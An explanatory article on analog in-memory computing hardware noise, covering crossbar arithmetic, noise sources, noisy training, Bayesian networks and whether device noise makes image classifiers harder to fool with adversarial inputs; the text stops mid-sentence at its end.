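# Using hardware noise on purpose: adversarial robustness and probabilistic inference in neural networks

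## How device noise enters a neural network, and the two uses proposed for it

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The multiplications make up most of the computation. A digital chip performs them exactly, apart from rounding, and normally gives the same answer for the same input each time.

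Analog hardware represents numbers as physical quantities, such as currents or light intensities, and computes with them using the physics of the device. This can save a great deal of energy, but it reduces precision. Every physical device deviates slightly from its intended value, and engineers call the random part of that deviation device noise. Most people who build analog chips try to suppress the noise or train networks to tolerate it, but some researchers have proposed using it. Noise might make a classifier harder to fool with inputs crafted to mislead it. It might also supply the random numbers that certain networks need to estimate how uncertain an answer is. Whether either idea can work depends on where the noise enters the computation and how it changes from one run to the next.

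### Multiplying with a grid of memory devices

Much of the work on both ideas concerns analog in-memory computing, which computes matrix-vector products inside the memory array that holds the weights. The array is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, the ratio of the current through it to the voltage across it, represents one weight. Several kinds of device can store a weight this way. In phase-change memory, part of the material switches between a crystalline phase that conducts well and a glassy phase that conducts poorly. In resistive memory, a thin conducting filament grows and dissolves inside an insulator.

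The chip applies a voltage V_i to each row. By Ohm's law, the device where row i meets column j passes a current of G_ij times V_i. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up, so the total at the foot of column j is

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i .$$

If two rows of the grid are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the devices in one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the devices pass 2 and 3 microamperes and the column delivers the sum, 5 microamperes. A neighbouring column with conductances of 40 and 20 microsiemens delivers 8 + 2 = 10 microamperes at the same moment. The grid has multiplied a two-by-two matrix by a vector, and a larger grid would need no more steps. On a digital processor, the number of operations grows with the square of the matrix size, as Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory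 computing systems*. An early projection by Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, put the energy efficiency of this approach at 40 to 140 times that of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

A conductance cannot be negative, so a weight on a real chip usually takes two devices, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. The circuit subtracts one current from the other. Many designs encode the input in the length of a constant-voltage pulse. Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into pulses and the resulting currents back into digital numbers.

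Now suppose that the 30-microsiemens device actually conducts 31. The first column delivers 5.1 microamperes, and the next layer receives a number that is 2 percent too large. Mannocci and colleagues write the general case as

$$\tilde{i} = (G + \delta G)(v + \delta v) + \delta i ,$$

with one error term for the conductances, one for the input voltages and one for the output currents.

### Where the deviations come from

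Whether an error stays the same between runs matters for both proposed uses. A fixed error arises once, when the chip is manufactured or programmed, and repeats in every later run. Fresh noise changes each time the chip reads the device. It also matters whether an error is systematic, meaning it could be calculated in advance from the circuit and the input, or random. Finally, errors on the weights grow with the input, unlike noise that the circuit adds to the output. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024), which reports attacks on a real phase-change chip, sorts noise in much the same way, using "non-recurrent" for fixed errors and "recurrent" for fresh noise.

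| Source | Fixed or fresh | Random or systematic | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Fixed | Random | Weights |
| Read noise | Fresh, though its slow part hardly changes over a short run | Random | Weights |
| Amplifier noise | Fresh | Random | Output |
| Drift | Changes slowly after programming | Mostly systematic, with random differences between devices | Weights |
| Quantization | Same in every run on the same input | Systematic | Inputs and output |
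| Wire resistance | Same in every run on the same input | Systematic | Output, by an amount that depends on all inputs and weights |

Programming error arises because a conductance is hard to set precisely. *Topology Optimization of Random Memristors for Input-Aware Dynamic SNN* (2024) attributes the error in filament devices to the random motion of ions as the filament forms and breaks. For phase-change devices, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, fit a formula to measurements in which the error's standard deviation rises from about 0.26 microsiemens for a target of zero to about 1.06 at the top of the range. Other memories behave differently. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) contrasts errors of constant size with errors proportional to the conductance, and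 places flash memory, in one mode of operation, close to the proportional case, where a weight near zero is nearly exact.

Read noise has two well-known forms. Random telegraph noise makes the current jump between distinct levels, and Brivio, Frascaroli and colleagues (2019), in *Stimulated Ionic Telegraph Noise in Filamentary Memristive Devices*, attribute it to defects around the filament that trap and release electrons. The other form, 1/f noise, is strongest at low frequencies, so much of it changes slowly and is hard to classify as fixed or fresh. The simulator of Le Gallo and colleagues draws the slow part once and holds it constant for a whole evaluation, but redraws the fast part for every matrix-vector product. An attacker who probes a chip for a few seconds may likewise find that part of the "fresh" noise barely changes.

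The strength of read noise depends heavily on the device. *Benchmarking Stochasticity behind Reproducibility* reports order-of-magnitude differences between tantalum-oxide devices, and between states of one device. Telegraph noise routinely limits filament-based oxide memories to less than 4 to 6 bits of resolution, according to *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026). The same paper puts the noise of a molecular device at no more than one part in 73,000 of its highest conductance, which is low enough for 14 bits. Designers can also reduce noise by reading for longer. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) uses a formula in which the reading time grows with the inverse square of the noise, so halving the noise takes a pulse four times as long. That formula covers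 only fast thermal and shot noise, and slow 1/f fluctuations are harder to average out.

The amplifiers and converters at the bottom of each column also add noise. In the standard model of Rasch and colleagues, this output noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 on a scale from −10 to 10, which is about half a step of the 8-bit converter.

Drift is the slow fall of a phase-change device's conductance after programming, as the glassy part of the material relaxes. It follows a power law,

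$$g(t) = g(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu} .$$

With a drift exponent of 0.05, near the low end of the averages that Rasch and colleagues give, a device first read 20 seconds after programming loses about 23 percent of its conductance in an hour and about half in a year. The chip can correct most of this by rescaling all outputs by a single factor, but the exponent varies between devices, which leaves errors in the weights. Newer devices drift much less. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) measured a median exponent of 0.006 for one of their designs, equivalent to a loss of about 3 percent in the first hour. Their small array reached more than 5 bits of effective precision, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they report as usual.

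Quantization and wire resistance are deterministic. A converter rounds the same current to the same number each time. Wire resistance lowers the voltage that distant devices receive, by an amount that depends on how much current the other devices on the wire draw. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, call this the most significant circuit imperfection. The drop is the same every time for a given matrix and input, so someone who knows the circuit can compute it, although it can look like noise to someone who does not.

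### How noise on the weights reaches the output

Suppose that each weight w_i carries an independent random error e_i with mean zero and standard deviation s. The column then computes

$$\sum_i (w_i + e_i)\,x_i = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i e_i x_i .$$

The second sum is the noise in the output. Variances of independent errors add, and multiplying an error by x_i multiplies its variance by x_i squared, so the variance of the sum is s² times the sum of the squared inputs. Its square root is

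$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = s\,\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2} = s\,\lVert x \rVert ,$$

or s times the length of the input vector. For x = (1, 2, 2) the length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and with s = 0.1 the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Rasch and colleagues sum variances in the same way, but let the variance of each weight grow with the weight's size.

Doubling the input doubles both the signal and this noise, which rises to 0.6, so their ratio stays the same. Amplifier noise does not scale with the input, so it distorts faint signals most. Independent weight errors partly cancel, but if all three weights were too large by 0.1, the errors would add up to 0.5.

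The figure of 0.3 holds for both fresh and fixed noise. It is the spread of repeated answers from a single chip when the noise is fresh, and the spread across many chips programmed with the same weights when the error is fixed. Each chip with fixed error gives a steady answer, because fixed errors on the weights amount to a slightly different set of weights.

In other hardware, noise has other physical sources. Light arrives as individual photons, so if a detector receives 10,000 on average, any one count will typically be off by about 100. In a small magnetic device with a low energy barrier, heat alone flips the magnetization back and forth between two directions at random.

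### Adversarial inputs and the people who make them

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change z that makes a classifier label x + z differently from the original input x. In practice, most attackers set a limit ε on how much any single pixel may change and look for the most damaging change within that limit.

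The usual tool is the gradient. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker changes the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right) .$$

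Each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. These tiny changes work because their effects on the loss add up. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values. If the loss were equally sensitive to each of them, changing them all this way would have about 55 times the typical effect of changes with random signs, which mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of their number.

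Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right) .$$

The projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. A single step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM, and more steps make the attack stronger. Roy and colleagues ran 30 steps against networks on exact digital hardware, and accuracy fell to zero once ε exceeded 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 256.

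Attacks can also work without gradients. The Square attack makes random changes to the image, queries the model after each one, and keeps the changes that increase the loss. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the queries run out. OnePixel searches for a single pixel whose change alters the answer. These attacks are weaker in some settings, but they help expose gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. If a network resists PGD but not Square, its defence is probably only masking gradients.

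Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and can either search as Square does or train a substitute network on those outputs and attack it, hoping that the attack also works on the original. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. An attacker can have the weights without knowing about the defence. In the study by Roy and colleagues, one white-box attacker has every weight but assumes that the network will run on an exact digital chip. Their adaptive white-box attacker runs the network forward on a model of the analog hardware and records each layer's output. To calculate the gradient backward, the attacker then assumes ideal arithmetic, because the hardware supports only the forward direction.

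Two measures appear throughout this literature and are easy to confuse. Accuracy under attack is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly when attacked, while attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack turns 45 of those 90 into errors while the other 10 stay wrong, the accuracy under attack is 45 percent and the attack success rate is 50 percent. The difference matters for noisy hardware, which often has lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unchanged images.

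### Networks with distributions for weights

An ordinary classifier attaches a score to each label, and people often read the scores as probabilities. As Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, explains, they are uncalibrated, and on inputs unlike the training data a network is often confidently wrong. A Bayesian neural network addresses this by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distribution expresses which weights are plausible in view of the training data D. To make a prediction, the network draws a full set of weights w_t, computes an answer, repeats this T times and averages:

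$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t), \qquad w_t \sim p(w \mid D) .$$

Suppose three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.6. The large differences between these plausible networks' predictions suggest that the training data did not determine the answer and that the user should be wary of it. Three draws of 0.6 have the same average, but in that case the picture is ambiguous under every plausible network.

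Sampling the weights adds computation because each draw requires its own pass through the network. If every weight has its own distribution, a network with a million weights needs 100 million random numbers for 100 draws on a single input. A common approximation gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws it as μ plus σ times a standard normal random number. This has the same form as the noisy weight w_i + e_i in a crossbar.

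### Noise as a defence and noise as a source of random draws

Noise could work as a defence because FGSM and PGD attacks need the gradient of the network that will process the image. If noise changes the weights each time the chip reads them, the attacker tunes the image against a different network from the one that evaluates it. Fixed and systematic errors can have a similar effect if the attacker prepares the image on a digital copy of the network. Roy and colleagues argue that no simple differentiable function describes the deviations, and that nobody can determine them without probing the hardware. Training may also contribute, since Mehonic (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, found that networks trained with simulated hardware errors resisted attacks significantly better.

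To defend against adversarial attacks, the noise must be unpredictable. Its exact distribution matters little as long as the network still classifies ordinary images well, and large differences between devices may even help. However, an attacker who cannot predict a single draw of the noise may still learn the average effect of many draws, and a fixed error gives no protection against an attacker who has measured it.

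In a Bayesian network, the hardware has to reproduce the μ and σ that training chose for each weight. If training sets σ to 0.1 and the devices supply 0.2, then for the input (1, 2, 2) the output has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the predictions look more uncertain than the data justify. The hardware must also draw new noise on every pass, because a fixed error gives the same output each time. The draws must be independent wherever the model assumes they are. Ordinary memory devices make it hard to set μ and σ separately, because their read noise depends on their conductance. Klein describes a photonic system that avoids this problem by using chaotic light, whose intensity fluctuates strongly, and an encoding that translates the desired variance into light intensities.

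A Bayesian network has no adversary, so its random numbers don't need to be secret. A digital pseudo-random generator would work equally well if its numbers had the right distribution, even though anyone could reproduce its entire output from its starting value. The choice between device noise and such a generator therefore depends on speed, energy and chip area.

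## Training a network with noise

Noisy training prepares a network for imperfect hardware by simulating the hardware's errors while the network learns. Engineers use it mainly to keep analog chips accurate. Some researchers have also reported that it makes networks harder to attack. That claim needs separate evidence, because the training prepares a network for random internal errors, not for an attacker's deliberate changes to the input.

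The training usually runs in software on an ordinary digital processor:

1. Take a batch of training examples and draw a random error e_i for every weight w_i, typically from a normal distribution with mean zero.
2. Run the examples through the network using the weights w_i + e_i, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Throw the errors away and apply the update to the clean weights w_i.
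5. Repeat with a new batch and new errors.

Suppose a clean weight is 0.50 and its random error is 0.03, so the forward pass uses 0.53. If the gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, step 4 subtracts 0.02 from 0.50 and stores 0.48. Subtracting it from 0.53 instead would let random errors accumulate in the weights over thousands of updates. Because the errors change on every pass, training cannot compensate for any particular error and has to find weights that work with most of them. These weights suit chips whose noise keeps changing as well as chips with fixed errors that nobody has measured.

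Most implementations simplify step 3 by leaving the noise out of the backward calculation. This shortcut matters most when the simulation includes rounding or other effects with no useful derivative. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compute each layer twice, with and without the simulated errors. They add the difference to the clean output as a constant, so the gradient calculation ignores it. When they sent gradients through the full noise simulation instead, the training loss of a small language model stayed near 4.0. With the shortcut, the loss fell below 2.0 within about 1,000 steps, and each step took roughly half as long.

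### What the noise adds to the loss

For small errors, a second-order expansion gives the loss at the perturbed weights:

$$L(w+e) \approx L(w) + \sum_i e_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} e_i e_j \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} .$$

Over many steps, training responds to the average of this expression. The errors have mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. Independent errors also make the average of e_i e_j zero unless i and j are the same weight, in which case it equals the variance s². That leaves

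$$\mathbb{E}\,L(w+e) \approx L(w) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2} .$$

Noisy training therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the curvature of that loss. For example, a network with one weight might have two equally good solutions, one in a wide valley where the second derivative is 2 and one in a narrow valley where it is 50. With s = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 in the wide valley and 0.25 in the narrow one, so training favours the wide valley, where an error in the weight raises the loss less.

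Noise on the input has a related effect. Take a network with a single output f(x), a squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², and independent noise of standard deviation r on every input value. The same expansion gives an average loss of

$$\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2 + \frac{r^2}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \frac{r^2}{2}(f-y)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} .$$

Christopher Bishop analysed this case in 1995, in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*. At the best fit, the errors f − y average to zero at each input, so the last term is zero, leaving a penalty on the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input. In a network with several outputs, these derivatives form a table called the input Jacobian, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries.

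### Why tolerating noise need not mean resisting attacks

To first order, a change δ to the input raises the loss by the sum of δ_i times ∂L/∂x_i. If no pixel may change by more than ε, a limit known as an L-infinity bound, the FGSM step gives the largest increase:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1 .$$

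For a gradient of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.06. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is (f − y) times the gradient of the output (the Jacobian), so training with input noise should weaken this attack by shrinking the Jacobian.

Training with noise gives only loose protection even against small attacks, because the training penalty depends on the sum of the squares of the gradient's components, while the effect of an attack depends on the sum of their absolute values. A network can therefore handle random noise of a given size per pixel and still fail against a coordinated change of the same size. For larger attacks, the first-order formula also no longer holds.

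Weight noise has an even weaker connection to adversarial robustness, because it does not directly penalize input gradients. A toy network that multiplies its input x by a weight w and then by a weight v computes f(x) = vwx. If the network fits its data, weight noise adds a penalty of ½s²x²(v² + w²). The sum of squares is 68 when v = 8 and w = 2, and 32 when v = w = 4, so training with weight noise favors the second pair. But both pairs compute 16x and have an input gradient of 16, so moving from the first pair to the second roughly halves the damage from weight errors without making the network harder to attack.

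Something similar can happen in a full-sized first layer, which computes z = Wx. Noise on W penalizes the sensitivity of the final output to each z_j. The input gradient depends on that sensitivity multiplied by W, so if W grows while the sensitivity shrinks, the input gradient may not change.

There is one direct connection between the two kinds of error. Changing the input by δ has exactly the same effect on the first layer as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to its weights, since

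$$\left(W + \frac{W\delta x^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x = Wx + W\delta .$$

Every attack is thus equivalent to some weight error, so a network that withstood every weight error up to a certain size would also withstand small attacks. Noisy training offers much less protection because it averages over random errors. In a layer with a million weights, the component of a random error in any one direction, including the one an attacker would choose, is typically only about a thousandth of the error's length.

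### Noisy training on phase-change memory

Noisy training works well for its original purpose of preparing networks for analog hardware, whether or not it also protects against attackers. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) trace the injection of weight noise to 1994 work by Murray and Edwards, who already had analog hardware in mind. Joshi and colleagues applied it to a much larger network, ResNet-32, which has 361,722 weights and sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

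They set the standard deviation of the training noise to 3.8 percent of the largest weight in each layer, because programmed conductances on their chip typically differed from their targets by 0.94 microsiemens, out of a maximum of 25. They also started from a network already trained without noise, adjusted the learning rate to match, and clipped each layer's weights at two standard deviations. Clipping prevents a single large weight from raising the noise on all the others in its layer. In simulations, omitting any one of these three measures lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point.

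Joshi and colleagues then stored each weight on two devices of a real chip, using 723,444 devices in total. They read the conductances back and ran the rest of the network in software, so the experiment includes the errors of the devices but not those of a complete analog circuit. Accuracy 25 seconds after programming was 93.75 percent, compared with 93.87 percent for the digital original. Drift was a bigger problem than noise. Without correction, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. Rescaling the output of each layer by a single factor kept accuracy above 92.6 percent for a day.

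Three years later, Rasch and colleagues tested noisy training on eleven networks with up to 108 million parameters, using a simulation that also covered converters, amplifiers and wires. The table gives some of the networks' error rates one hour after programming.

| Network and task | Digital | Analog, ordinary training | Analog, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5.80% | 13.14% | 6.99% |
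| ResNet-50, large photographs (ImageNet) | 23.87% | 36.51% | 24.83% |
| WideResNet-50, large photographs (ImageNet) | 21.53% | 34.14% | 23.76% |
| LSTM, predicting the next word | 72.90% | 73.11% | 73.00% |
| RNN-T, transcribing speech | 11.80% | 12.33% | 12.36% |

The image classifiers recovered most of the accuracy they had lost. The last two networks in the table, which are recurrent (they process a sequence step by step), had lost little. To compare such different tasks, Rasch and colleagues put accuracy on a scale where random guessing scores 0 percent and the digital original scores 100 percent. After an hour, five of the eleven networks were within 1 percent of the original, and all eleven scored above 97 percent.

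In the same study, Rasch and colleagues increased one imperfection at a time until each produced the same average error in a matrix-vector product. At that level of error, noise on the inputs and outputs of the array reduced accuracy far more than errors on the weights did, which casts doubt on the usual focus on weights.

### How networks come to tolerate noise

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) studied how training with noise changes small networks. They added noise to the output of one layer at a time and measured how much it took to bring accuracy halfway down to the level of guessing. Networks trained with noise of a fixed size developed larger weights, which made the signal larger relative to the noise. The growth depended heavily on batch normalization, which gives a layer's outputs a standard mean and spread. In a small image classifier with batch normalization,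 average weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the size they reached when the researchers confined them to the range from −1 to 1. Without batch normalization, confining the weights made little difference.

Enlarging all the weights mostly fails to reduce the relative effect of noise on a crossbar, because the largest weight has to fit the largest available conductance. If all the weights double, the factor that converts conductance to weight also doubles, and so does the error. Joshi and colleagues included this limit in their training by scaling the noise with the largest weight.

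When the noise multiplied a layer's signals instead of adding to them, the signals in some networks with batch normalization became nearly binary, with values in two clusters, one of them around zero. Zero multiplied by noise is still zero, so the next layer could still tell the clusters apart. Some layers tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 10 billion while the network lost at most ten percentage points of accuracy.

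The structure of the noise also matters. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, simulated kinds of noise previously observed in an optical neural network. Their main test used a network with 20 hidden neurons that recognized handwritten digits. A network trained with moderate independent noise on each neuron matched the noise-free network's accuracy of nearly 90 percent with the noise off, and did better with it on.

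Training helped more when the noise added the same random value to all 20 neurons. The network became almost completely immune, even to stronger noise than it had trained with, probably because output weights can cancel a shift common to all the neurons. Noise that multiplied all the neurons by the same factor made almost no difference to training. This network's outputs have no added constants, so a common positive factor doesn't change which output is largest, and training has little to correct. In both cases the network's tolerance is specific to one pattern of disturbance, which an attacker has no reason to use.

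Training at a single noise level can also leave a network poorly prepared for others. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) simulated hardware whose noise changes with temperature and age, and found that accuracy fell as the noise moved away from the training level. They instead drew a new noise strength for every training image. To score this method, they plotted accuracy across a range of noise levels and compared the area under the curve with that of an ideal in which a separately trained network handles each level. The score rose from 72.3 to 97.3 percent of the ideal on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5 to 89.9 percent on the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset. Reading these percentages as accuracies would overstate the gain. The method also helped little when the expected noise was weak. At the lowest level, the CIFAR-10 score rose only from 37.9 to 43.2 percent.

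How precisely designers need to know the noise therefore depends on its strength. Joshi and colleagues found that, for the modest errors of their phase-change chip, a fairly broad range of noise levels in training gave similar results.

### Language models

Large language models are hard to train with noise because their developers rarely publish the training data and repeating the training would cost too much. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, had the original model generate the training text, then trained a copy under noise to reproduce the original's predictions, a technique called distillation. The noise was 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight in each column. Results improved as the text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but not noticeably after that. Twenty billion tokens was less than 1 percent of what the original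 models had trained on.

Under simulated noise based on real hardware, the adapted versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B performed about as well as digital models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Training a model to withstand rounding did not prepare it for analog noise. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to rounding errors, which are the same every time. Joshi and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in ResNet-32, which lost more than a percentage point of accuracy on phase-change memory after training for 4-bit weights.

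Training a small add-on takes less computation than training the whole model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes adding a few weights to Llama 3.1 8B and training them with noise, which raised the model's accuracy under analog noise from 38 to 71 percent. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, likewise keep the original weights fixed on the analog array and train only the added ones.

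Much of the accuracy can apparently be recovered without any training. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, rewrite each layer so that it computes the same function in a form that suits the array. They subtract the average input and handle its contribution digitally. They also mix the weights through a reversible rotation, which spreads out unusually large values. This lowers the maximum weight, so the same error in conductance causes a smaller error in the weight. In simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, the method raised accuracy from 37.4 to 82.9 percent for the image classifier ViT-B/16 and from 27.0 to 72.2 percent for the language model Phi-4. Both results are within 2.2 percentage points of the digital originals.

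This method also shows that a network can become far more tolerant of hardware errors without becoming harder to attack. On exact hardware, the rewritten network gives the same output as the original for every input, so it has the same input gradients and adversarial inputs. On noisy hardware, only the remaining noise could make it harder to attack.

### Does noisy training alone stop attacks?

Some evidence suggests that sensitivity to input changes and sensitivity to hardware errors are correlated. In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the loss gradient changes when an image changes slightly at random. They sorted images by this curvature and ran them through simulated phase-change hardware. For ResNet-18 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, hardware errors caused mistakes on 1.34 percent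 of images in the lowest-curvature tenth and 13.75 percent in the highest-curvature tenth. The high-curvature images often showed blurred, partly hidden or oddly angled objects.

An image that a network barely classifies correctly is probably easy to push into the wrong class by any means, which would explain the pattern. But Sharma and colleagues compared different images within one network and did not retrain it with noise or attack it, so their result does not show whether noisy training lowers the curvature of the images at risk.

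Ye, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the robustness of analog deep neural networks*, give a mathematical guarantee that predictions stay the same for weight changes within a certain range. Their training worked best with dropout, which sets randomly chosen signals to zero. In principle, a guarantee that covered every small change to the first layer's weights would also cover small changes to the image, by the identity given earlier. But their experiments perturbed weights and did not test attacks on the input.

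Mehonic, Dovydas Joksas and two other co-authors ran the most direct test. They simulated a small network with 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which classified the greyscale pictures of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Some of the simulated devices were stuck in their lowest conductance state, which is a fixed error rather than random noise. A different random 10 or 20 percent of the devices failed in each training step, so the network had to cope with failures in general.

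Such failures are severe. Each weight depends on two devices, so if 20 percent of devices fail independently, 36 percent of weights have at least one faulty device. In Mehonic and colleagues' mapping, a weight of zero sets both devices to the middle of their range. If the positive device then sticks at the bottom of its range, the weight becomes minus half the largest weight.

With 20 percent of devices stuck, the network trained with failures was more accurate than the conventional one on unchanged images, and it stayed more accurate as the attack grew stronger. A network trained for a 20 percent failure rate also did better on hardware with 10 percent of devices stuck than one trained for 10 percent.

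These results do not show that the training itself made the network resistant. The only attack was single-step FGSM, and the attacker computed it on an ideal network without stuck devices rather than on the network that classified the image. An attacker who had measured the stuck devices, or who used PGD, might have done much better.

The networks also differ in clean accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack lowers a conventional network from 60 to 30 percent and a noise-trained network from 80 to 40 percent by turning correct answers into wrong ones. The second network is ten points more accurate under attack, but the attack success rate is 50 percent for both. Its entire advantage comes from tolerating the broken devices better. Isolating the effect of training would require attacking both networks on fault-free hardware, using each network's own gradients. The published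 comparisons do not include that test.

Mehonic and co-authors speculate that the training works like noise injection, which earlier research had linked to attack resistance. The study they cite gives this idea limited support. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, reported improved resistance to a range of attacks, including FGSM, PGD and attacks without access to gradients. But they combined noise with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that have already been attacked. Adversarial training is itself a defence, so their result cannot isolate the effect of noise.

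Their method replaces each weight v_i with

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i ,$$

where η_i is normal noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and training chooses α, the strength of the noise. On clean images alone, training would tend to push α towards zero, because near a good solution noise adds to the loss. Training on attacked images can give the network a reason to keep the noise. The noise also remains active after training, so the attacker faces a network that changes from run to run. Cherupally and colleagues (2022) brought this line of work closer to hardware by using noise measured on three resistive-memory chips.

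Training with noise may still help indirectly, by allowing a network to run with more noise than it could otherwise tolerate. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02, added only after training, reduced one network to random guessing. Training with noise restored its accuracy. Raising the noise to 0.07 then further improved resistance to attacks, with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Any such gain depends on how well the attacker handles the randomness. Passing the standard checks for masked gradients does not prove that a network is safe, as the title of *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) indicates.

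## How analog errors weaken attacks prepared on a digital copy

An attacker who has a network's weights but not the analog chip that runs it can load the weights onto an ordinary computer, craft an adversarial image there and submit it to the chip. Some of these images fail because the chip computes something slightly different from the digital copy. Researchers at Purdue and Yale measured this effect in simulations and described it as robustness that comes with the hardware. Lammie and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that none of these studies checked the results on a real chip. The simulations also show that the protection depends on the difference between the attacker's digital copy and the chip, and has little to do with randomness.

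### Two ways for an attack to miss

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the digital copy and h the gradient on the analog network. To first order, an FGSM step prepared on the digital copy changes the loss on the analog network by

$$\epsilon\sum_i h_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i) .$$

Changing a pixel raises the analog network's loss if the two gradients have the same sign at that pixel and lowers it if the signs differ. Suppose the digital gradient g is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), the analog gradient h is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), and the attack changes each pixel by ε = 0.1. The attack raises the loss by 0.06 on the digital copy but by only 0.04 on the analog network. Many signs have to differ to weaken the attack much. If all pixels count equally and 10 percent of them move the wrong way, the attack still causes 80 percent of the increase in loss that it would cause if every sign matched.

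Analog errors also change the network's score for each label. Suppose the correct label leads the best wrong label by 2.0 points on the digital copy, and an attack turns that lead into a deficit of 0.3. If the hardware's errors happen to add 0.5 to the correct label's score relative to the wrong one, the correct label leads by 0.2 on the analog network and the attack fails there. A stronger attack that left a deficit of 2.6 would succeed on both networks.

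The errors can just as easily shift a score the other way and make the hardware misclassify an image that the digital copy gets right. On unchanged images the errors mostly do harm, because the digital copy already classifies most of them correctly. After an effective attack it misclassifies most images, so there are more mistakes for the errors to correct than correct results for them to change. Hardware errors should therefore help most against attacks that push many images just past the decision boundary, and help little against much weaker or much stronger attacks.

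### Three simulated crossbars

Roy and colleagues simulated crossbars using *GENIEx* (2020), a small two-layer neural network that predicts the current in each column from the input voltages and the conductances. They trained it on detailed circuit simulations that included the resistance of the wires and of the circuits at the edges of the array. They then summarized the errors of each crossbar in a non-ideality factor:

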